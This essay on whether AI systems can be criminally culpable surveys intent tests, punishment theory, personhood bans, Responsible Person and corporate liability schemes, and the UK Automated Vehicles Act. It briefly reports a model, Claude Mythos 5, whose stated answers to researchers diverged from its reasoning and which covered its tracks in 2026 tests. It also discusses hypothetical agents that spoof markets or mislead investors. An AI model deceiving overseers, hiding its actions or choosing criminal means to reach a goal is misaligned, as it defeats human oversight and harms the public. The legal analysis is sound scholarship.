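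Software's intent is easier to investigate than a human defendant's, because engineers can run the software again in a simulation. If a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian swerves in the simulation to follow pedestrians who move, but ignores them on cloudy days, it is probably hitting them to get rid of their shadows.

Abbott and Sarch would attribute knowledge of a fact to an AI that had enough of the right dispositions, such as saying that the fact was practically certain if asked, acting as if it were, and changing its plans if it learned otherwise. Recklessness would require similar evidence that the AI was aware of a substantial risk.

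These signs can conflict. In the British tests of 2026, Claude Mythos 5's reasoning about whether its targets were real did not always match its answers to researchers' direct questions. The standard of "enough" dispositions is imprecise, and a court would have to decide whether to give more weight to the model's answers or its reasoning.

Abbott and Sarch do not apply these tests to their leading example, the Harvard shopper, and the result would be awkward for them. The shopper plausibly meant to buy radioactive material, since it would presumably have looked for another seller if the first had run out. But it wasn't trying to kill students, and nothing in the story suggests it would have done anything differently to make their deaths more likely. Nor is there any sign that it knew they would die, and it may have had no information about what radiation does to people. So the AI might be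 guilty of an illegal purchase but not of murder, or of any homicide that requires awareness of a risk.

A prosecutor might still try constructive liability, because the machine, unlike the humans, would have a base crime in the illegal purchase. If asked, a shopper that ran on a modern language model would probably answer that radioactive material in a dormitory could kill someone. That would bring it closer to recklessness, although the answer wouldn't show that it had considered the danger before buying.

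The tests work better for the car that hits people in striped shirts, and for the self-taught trader. Nerantzi and Sartor also believe that some AI agents can form intentions in the sense that criminal law requires. The trader's cancelled orders are spoofing only because of its plan, just as taking a bicycle is theft only if the taker means to keep it. The trader's final goal is profit, which is lawful, but the trader chooses a criminal means to reach it. For agents like this, the narrow challenge has a reasonable answer.

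In a footnote, Abbott and Sarch concede a remaining problem. Suppose one car's code contains something like a rule to run over anyone who makes a rude gesture at it, and another car does the same thing because of machine learning that nobody can explain. It would be arbitrary to punish only the first. Behavioural tests reduce this problem, since engineers could check whether each car pursues people who gesture at it, but they don't remove it if the court also wants to know why the car does so.

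### Is intention enough?

Nerantzi and Sartor think that an agent can intend a crime and still not be guilty of it. It is fair for a court to ask what a defendant intended only if the defendant can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Infants and some people with mental disorders can act intentionally without this ability. A machine that maximises its expected gains responds to reasons of self-interest, but the harm it does to others is not a reason for it. Nerantzi and Sartor conclude that harm is not a crime if no human or machine is culpable for it, even if it is tragic.

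Abbott and Sarch can reply that they are defending a less demanding, legal notion of culpability. Someone who refrains from theft only because they fear prison is still obeying the law. But a five-year-old who deliberately pushes another child in front of a car, changing direction when the victim steps aside, also passes the test for purpose and shows little regard for the victim's life, and courts don't convict five-year-olds. Abbott and Sarch treat an illegal act as proof of insufficient regard only if the defendant has no defence, and lack of capacity is a defence. They therefore need to explain what an AI can do that a five-year-old can't. The ability to process information about people's interests may be part of the answer, but they don't say how much would be enough.

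Psychopaths are a harder case for the critics. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, discusses Abbott and Sarch and takes seriously the comparison between AIs and psychopaths, which usually appears in headlines. Some psychopaths hold down jobs and plan carefully, but lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion. In one study, researchers asked psychopaths why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, and some answered that it isn't socially acceptable. They knew the rule but seemed to treat it as etiquette. An AI agent may likewise be good at pursuing goals and talking about morality without any moral feeling.

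Yet criminal law generally holds psychopaths responsible. Nerantzi argues that this comparison can support either of two conclusions. If the lack of moral emotions is a good reason to excuse machines, it may also be a reason to excuse psychopaths, which would mean widening the insanity defence. If psychopaths should remain responsible, a lack of moral emotions can't by itself excuse AI. Nerantzi reports that Lagioia and Sartor took roughly this second position in 2020, arguing that an ability to reason about means and ends could be enough for criminal responsibility, though Sartor and Nerantzi require more than this in a later article.

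But the comparison removes only one obstacle. Psychopaths are conscious, can suffer, and can reconsider their goals, while the AI agents Nerantzi has in mind pursue goals that people gave them. Any of these differences would let someone consistently convict a psychopath and excuse a machine. Nerantzi traces the disagreement to different ideas of what criminal law is for. If a conviction should be a true statement about the defendant's blameworthiness, what goes on inside the defendant is crucial. If criminal law is mainly a tool for social cooperation, people could choose to hold machines responsible when that is useful. Abbott and Sarch's behavioural notion of culpability fits the second view much better.

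Some philosophers think a machine could deserve blame. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley responds to Robert Sparrow, who objects to autonomous weapons partly because nobody could appropriately be punished for their war crimes. Sparrow imagines an armed autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Cogley argues that a robot able to do a soldier's job will have to distinguish combatants from civilians, will sometimes get this wrong, and will need to respond to human criticism to improve. Cogley calls the internal state this requires "machine guilt". The robot doesn't have to feel anything, but it must represent an action as wrong, represent how serious the wrong was, and change its future behaviour accordingly.

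One purpose of blame is to get wrongdoers to acknowledge what they did. Cogley reasons that a robot with machine guilt could do this, so it could deserve blame within the area it was trained for. But criticism may improve a robot's behaviour, and that does not show that the robot deserves it. It is also uncertain whether future robots will respond to criticism as Cogley hopes or cover their tracks, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

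Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, separate these questions. They argue that there is some reason to blame AI systems if doing so still serves enough of blame's useful functions, such as changing the target's future behaviour. They don't count retribution among these functions, because they reject the idea that harming the guilty is good in itself and doubt that blame can harm a machine anyway. Other reasons can outweigh this one, and it doesn't depend on the machine being blameworthy. That makes their argument more plausible than Cogley's, but less useful to a prosecutor, because a conviction declares the defendant guilty and the usefulness of blaming something is no evidence of guilt.

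### Would it be punishment?

Suppose a court convicts an AI and orders its deletion. Bhargava and Velasquez ask what it would mean to hold a self-driving car responsible for a death, and whether we should put a virus in its software. They compare this to shooting arrows at the sky to punish it for a tornado. Abbott and Sarch approach the question through H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment, which has five parts:

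- It involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant.
- It is for an offence against legal rules.
- It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
- Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
- The authority that imposes it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

An owner who deletes a dangerous program is not punishing it, because no court has convicted it of anything. Deletion after a conviction could meet the last four conditions if an AI can be an offender. The first condition is harder to meet, because the program would not find deletion unpleasant.

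Abbott and Sarch point out that a punishment's consequences only have to be *normally* unpleasant. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison to further his political aims, but prison was still a punishment. The comparison is weak because Breivik was an exception among people, who normally dislike prison, whereas no program of the kind they discuss dislikes deletion.

They also suggest that punishment might only need to damage the offender's interests, whether or not the offender feels it. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that a living thing can do well or badly by the standards of its own form of life. Drought is bad for a plant even though the plant feels nothing. An AI has functions too, so deletion might be bad for it in the same limited sense. Joel Feinberg accepted that we call things good or bad for plants, but he held that real interests require desires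 and aims, which in turn require some kind of awareness.

Abbott and Sarch leave this dispute open, but Foot's view gives them less help than they need. Her standards for living things don't depend on what people want from those things, while a shopping program's functions come from its designers. Abbott and Sarch also need an AI to have interests that punishment can damage, which is in tension with their earlier argument that strict liability can't wrong an AI because it has no interests. They could say that thin interests are enough for punishment but not for protection from injustice. They would then have to explain why the same interests matter in one case and not the other.

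If punishment must harm its target, Cogley avoids the problem by using the term "punishment*" for destroying or disabling a robot to condemn what it did. Cogley thinks this might be an improvement, because punishment* could teach, deter or restore trust without making the robot suffer. It wouldn't satisfy the desire to see a wrongdoer hurt, but Cogley doesn't think that desire deserves much respect.

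Abbott and Sarch also consider convicting the AI without punishing it. On this view, a conviction requires only that the defendant broke a rule in a way that a court can sensibly describe as culpable, so the defendant need not be able to suffer. The sentence could fall on people who had agreed in advance to take responsibility for the system. This deals with Hart's first condition, but it doesn't answer the eligibility challenge, because the court still has to call the machine culpable. Unless somebody is sentenced, a conviction would also do little to deter developers. Abbott and Sarch say that, as a last resort, the law could call it punishment because doing so has good consequences, even if the idea is confused.

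All of this assumes that the AI is not conscious. Abbott and Sarch exclude conscious machines, which they regarded in 2019 as science fiction. If an AI could suffer, it would be much easier to say that a court had punished it, but harder to justify the punishment. Abbott and Sarch accept that it would be unfair to make an animal suffer greatly just to deter others, and they say a similar objection would apply to an AI with feelings. Strict liability could then wrong the machine, and a court could no longer ignore the desert constraint when it sentenced a machine to deter developers.

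## If AI is not punished, who should answer for the harm?

Abbott and Sarch answer most of the objections to punishing AI, but still recommend against it because of its drawbacks and the legal changes it would require.

### The costs of convicting a machine

The trials would be expensive because a court would need expert evidence about how an AI worked to decide what it intended or knew. Abbott and Sarch admit that their tests for this are only a sketch. Strict liability would avoid the inquiry, but only if a legislature rewrote the voluntary act requirement. Enforcement could also fail, since an AI that ran on a blockchain, spread over many computers with nobody in charge, might be very hard to switch off after a conviction.

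Punishing an AI would also hurt innocent people, a problem known as spillover. Mulligan gives the example of an owner who loses a robot that is unique, or worth far more than the damage it did. Abbott and Sarch answer that most punishment has this effect. A prison sentence harms the prisoner's children, and a fine on a company harms shareholders who knew nothing about the crime. They would limit the spillover by reprogramming an AI instead of destroying it, or by making its operators set up a fund in advance to cover penalties. They also mention legal scholar Will Thomas's proposal to pay a company's fine partly out of the bonuses of managers who contributed to the crime.

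Thomas's remedy wouldn't work in a Hard AI Crime, because there are no guilty managers. Abbott and Sarch suggest that spillover may matter less in these cases, since punishing the AI may have little connection to anyone innocent. But they also hope the punishment will deter owners and developers, and deleting a system will make them more careful only if they lose something by it. That loss would fall entirely on people who did nothing criminal, so spillover is how the punishment is supposed to work rather than a side effect.

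### Should AI become a legal person?

A court can only convict something that has legal personality, the status of being able to hold rights or duties in law. Companies have it and can own property, make contracts and commit crimes, but they can't vote or marry. An AI's legal personality could be even more limited, consisting only of duties.

Abbott and Sarch still worry about rights creep, the tendency for rights to multiply. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis warned in a Supreme Court dissent that companies with too many rights could come to dominate the state. Abbott and Sarch think later decisions bore this out. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' independent political spending, and in *Hobby Lobby* (2014) it recognised a for-profit company's claim to religious belief. They also fear that legal personality would encourage people to treat AI systems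 as human. Vulnerable users might trust the systems too much, others might attack them, and some people might grow anxious about their own standing in society.

The history of companies doesn't show that punishment leads to rights, though. The Supreme Court was already treating companies as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment in the 1880s, before it upheld a federal criminal conviction of a company in 1909. Both modern decisions relied heavily on the rights of the people behind the company, and an AI has no members whose rights could justify giving it rights. Rights creep is possible, but it's one of the weaker reasons for not punishing AI.

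Lawmakers have considered the question several times since 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to look into "electronic personality" for robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the EU never adopted it.

Some American states have gone further and banned AI personhood. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho enacted a ban in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, objects and the environment. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that both houses of Tennessee's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 excluding AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists Tennessee as the fourth state with a ban.

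More may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. According to AI Frontiers, bills of this type, in Ohio and elsewhere, would also prevent an AI from being held responsible for a harm, which would rule out convicting one.

A later legislature can repeal these laws, and they don't bind Congress, so The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it says they close the question permanently. But they make Abbott and Sarch's advice easier to follow, because a state with a ban would probably have to repeal it before its courts could convict an AI.

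The bans on AI liability don't settle who should answer for the harm instead. Some supporters want to stop companies from avoiding responsibility by blaming their products. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a study of these bills, argues that the law can already hold several parties responsible, and that banning AI liability does nothing to make companies more accountable.

England and Wales have not banned legal personality for AI, but no AI there has it, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives arguments for and against granting it. Legal personality could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' debts, and give the systems a reason to behave safely. But developers could use AI systems as "liability shields", and a system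 would need its own money before anyone could hold it meaningfully accountable. The Commission considers it unclear whether any current system is advanced enough for legal personality, expects the idea to come up more often, and proposes no reforms.

### The Responsible Person

Abbott and Sarch would begin with new offences for people, modelled on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American hacking statute. An "AI Abuse Act" could make it a crime to use AI maliciously or recklessly, or to fail to design, test, train, deploy and monitor it responsibly.

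They say this would be of limited use against Hard AI Crimes, which by definition have no culpable human. It might help more than they suggest, because an offence of careless testing would let prosecutors bring charges after incidents like those of 2026, if they could prove the carelessness.

For the cases that remain, Abbott and Sarch propose that every AI should have a Responsible Person, a human or company that answers for it in law. A public register could record these names, and operating an AI without naming a Responsible Person would be an offence, like driving without a licence. But nobody can predict which programs will commit unforeseeable crimes, so the register might have to include every AI, however harmless it seemed, and the paperwork could outweigh the benefit.

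They therefore prefer a default rule, which finds the Responsible Person only when one is needed:

1. For a commercial product, it is the manufacturer or supplier.
2. For anything else, it is the owner.
3. If there is no owner, it is the developer.
4. If nobody can identify the developer, it is the user. The same might apply if there are a great many developers, as with some open-source software.

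If one AI creates another, the owner of the first can be held responsible for the second. The people involved in a non-commercial system could agree in advance that somebody else would be responsible, but suppliers of commercial products could not shift their liability to consumers. A company that names an individual would have to choose an executive, so that it couldn't set up a junior employee to take the blame. The rule would still not cover a non-commercial AI with no owner, identifiable developer or user, though Abbott and Sarch think such an AI may be only hypothetical.

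The Responsible Person would have legal duties to supervise the AI and take care over it, and breaching those duties negligently or recklessly would be a crime. This would punish the person for their own conduct, not the AI's. A bolder version would impose strict liability, making the Responsible Person guilty whenever the AI committed a Hard AI Crime, however careful they had been.

Neither version works well for the Harvard shopper, the program that unforeseeably bought radioactive material and caused students' deaths. If Harvard bought the program, the Responsible Person is its supplier, and if Harvard wrote it, the Responsible Person is Harvard. In this hypothetical case, the Responsible Person took reasonable care either way. A negligence offence would therefore leave the deaths unpunished, as current law does, while a strict liability offence would convict an innocent party.

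Abbott and Sarch write that strict criminal liability for designers amounts to punishing the innocent, and they have "serious reservations" about applying it to Responsible Persons. It might be tolerable if the penalty were only a fine and society needed assurance that somebody was controlling an especially serious risk. But they would keep strict liability as a last resort for unusually dangerous activities, and they doubt that using AI is one. In some fields it may soon be unreasonable *not* to use AI, for example if self-driving cars become safer than human drivers. They were also not convinced in 2019 that Hard AI Crime was a big enough problem to justify strict liability.

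Strict liability can be defended for a Responsible Person who signs a register, because that person accepted the risk. But the default rule assigns the role to people who never agreed to it. A hobbyist who owned a shopping program could become criminally liable for a death without having heard of the scheme.

So Abbott and Sarch settle on the negligence version, which they call "an attractive approach to dealing with Hard AI Crime", though it is better described as a way to reduce the number of such crimes. The law could impose specific duties, such as requiring anyone running a shopping agent to restrict it to approved sellers and have a person check unusual orders. If Harvard skipped those checks, a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen radioactive parcels, but the conviction would be for failing to supervise, not for killing anyone. Abbott and Sarch claim that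 convicting the Responsible Person would provide much of the expressive benefit of convicting the AI. But if Harvard did everything the law required and students still died, nobody would be guilty, and there would be no conviction to provide that benefit.

That result may be acceptable. *AI and the Law* points out that people are not liable for every harm they cause either. A gap in liability matters when it defeats the purpose of the law.

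### Companies and deployers

Slabe wants to make AI companies criminally liable, using as a template the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, created in 2023. Under that offence, if someone acting for a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures.

Under Slabe's version, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above some threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence would cover tests like those of 2026. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The prosecution would not need to prove what the AI intended, or that its conduct matched the definition of another crime.

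*AI and the Law* gives the example of a company that lets an AI write to its investors. The AI learns that false statements bring in more money, and no employee reads the messages. Misleading investors this way is an offence in Britain if done knowingly or recklessly, but the company may not have known about any particular falsehood, and the risk may have looked too small to make it reckless. Under Slabe's offence, the court would instead ask what the company had done to stop its system from causing harm.

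Slabe also considers a simpler proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an AI that a company controls and benefits from as its employee. Slabe objects that the company's safeguards would then make no difference to its guilt, and that a court would have to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability too, because convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

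For the Harvard shopper, then, a careful developer would go free under either Slabe's offence or a negligent Responsible Person offence. The two offences differ in who has to prove whether the developer was careful. The company knows how it tested its system, and the prosecution usually doesn't, so moving the burden of proof to the company would make it easier to convict careless companies. But a careful company with poor records could also be convicted. That is a drawback, though a smaller one than it would be for a person facing prison.

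*AI Crime*, a research project described by the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, focuses instead on the people who put AI agents to work. It treats AI agents as a new category between persons and things, which can intend a crime but can't be culpable for it. Only people who fail to build a mechanism for obeying the law into an agent, or who delegate to one carelessly, would be eligible for punishment.

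This gives a prosecutor a definite omission to look for, but the offence's effect depends on how good the mechanism has to be. If any mechanism will do, companies will install a cheap one, but if it has to work, a company will be liable whenever the mechanism fails, which is in effect strict liability.

Wilson (2024), in *Governing “Things”*, would move away from punishment altogether. Wilson compares punishing AI to old trials of animals, such as the 1494 case in which a French court had a pig hanged for killing a child. Wilson surveys alternatives including a right to have a human make certain decisions, a right to contest automated ones, broad statements of principle, and the European Union's AI Act, which regulates systems according to risk. Wilson expects rules for developers before release will probably make remedies after the event unnecessary.

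This is too hopeful. A right to contest automated decisions, which helps when an algorithm refuses someone a loan, does not help a person poisoned by a parcel. Pre-release rules can prevent many harms, but the agents in the 2026 tests did damage before or outside any ordinary release. Some victims will also need a remedy however good the rules are.

Wilson also describes a remedy that resembles punishing an AI. In several cases, the US Federal Trade Commission has made companies, including Cambridge Analytica and WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The regulator acted against the companies for their own misconduct, so it did not have to find an algorithm guilty or give it legal personality. A legislature could use the same approach to let courts order the deletion of dangerous systems.

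### Compensation without a conviction

Victims may care more about compensation than about a conviction, and making a careful person pay damages is much less troubling than convicting them. Abbott and Sarch would therefore consider making the Responsible Person liable only in civil law, possibly under strict liability. They point out that existing civil law has gaps, because a negligence claim requires carelessness, a product liability claim usually requires a defect in a commercial product, and a contract claim usually requires a contract with the person being sued.

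Negligence law may cover even harms that nobody can explain. *AI and the Law* gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that injures a baby for reasons nobody can discover. The exact cause doesn't have to be foreseeable, and a maker could foresee that a robot moving around a home might somehow hurt a child. But a maker that took every reasonable precaution would not be liable.

The European Union has closed part of this gap. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can often claim against an importer or another business in the supply chain. Judges must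 consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. They can order companies to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect when the technology is too complicated for the victim to prove one.

Suppose a European university had bought the shopper from a software company. The students' families would have a strong claim, since people are entitled to expect that a shopping program won't send radioactive material to student housing. The company might still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although countries can remove that defence. The directive wouldn't apply if volunteers had written the program and given it away, because it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers injury, property damage and lost data but not purely financial losses,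 so the victims of a self-taught AI trader that manipulated the market couldn't claim under it.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of those victims by making it easier to prove in court that somebody's fault had led an AI to cause harm. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's own rules. Britain may change its law as well. The Law Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* announcement mentions a planned project on product liability that will consider AI.

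Abbott and Sarch's last alternative is a fund that would compensate victims of Hard AI Crime regardless of who was at fault. Owners, developers or users of AI would pay for it through a small tax. The United States already does this for vaccines, which benefit almost everyone but in rare cases cause serious injury, with a tax on each vaccine.

Of these proposals, a fund would help the families of the Harvard students most, because they could receive money even if everyone had been careful. But it would also be the least effective at preventing more deaths. A flat tax costs careless and careful developers the same amount, so it would have to rise with risk to be a deterrent. AI harms are also much more varied than vaccine injuries, so it would be harder to decide who qualifies for payment.

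Nerantzi and Sartor think civil law is too weak for Hard AI Crimes in general. Civil and administrative sanctions may not apply at all, and when they do, the profit from a crime may exceed the penalty a company can expect. This is a good objection to ordinary damages. If victims rarely discover market manipulation, a company that compensates only those who sue can still profit. But the objection concerns the size of the sanction, and a legislature can let regulators fine companies several times what they gained. Manipulation that nobody detects would be just as much of a problem for a criminal court as for a civil one.

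Even large civil penalties may not fully replace criminal law. Slabe argues that damages move money between two parties without condemning the conduct, while a criminal court can condemn a company publicly, order it to withdraw a model, and supervise its reforms. That is a good reason to keep criminal law for careless companies, but it doesn't justify convicting careful ones.

### A law for self-driving cars

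The United Kingdom has passed a law that resembles the Responsible Person scheme. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as dangerous driving. They must still take over when the car gives a valid signal to do so, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. The government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

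Under the Act, if a car drives dangerously, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation, but the driver's criminal liability does not simply transfer to the company. Criminal penalties are mainly for companies that give the regulator false safety information or withhold information, and they are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. A separate Act of 2018 makes the insurer pay compensation when a self-driving car causes an accident. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

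In the case of the car that deliberately hits people in striped shirts, the British scheme would take the cars off the road and pay the victims. Nobody would be guilty of a crime if the makers had been careful and had told the regulator everything they knew. Parliament accepted that outcome in return for clear responsibility and quick compensation, which is close to what Abbott and Sarch recommend.

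It also chose the kind of advance approval that they thought too burdensome for AI in general. Such approval is practical for cars because there are a limited number of models, each does one job, and the government already decides which vehicles may use the road. A general-purpose AI agent can do jobs as different as shopping and trading shares, so a regulator would find it much harder to say in advance what safe behavior means for such an agent.
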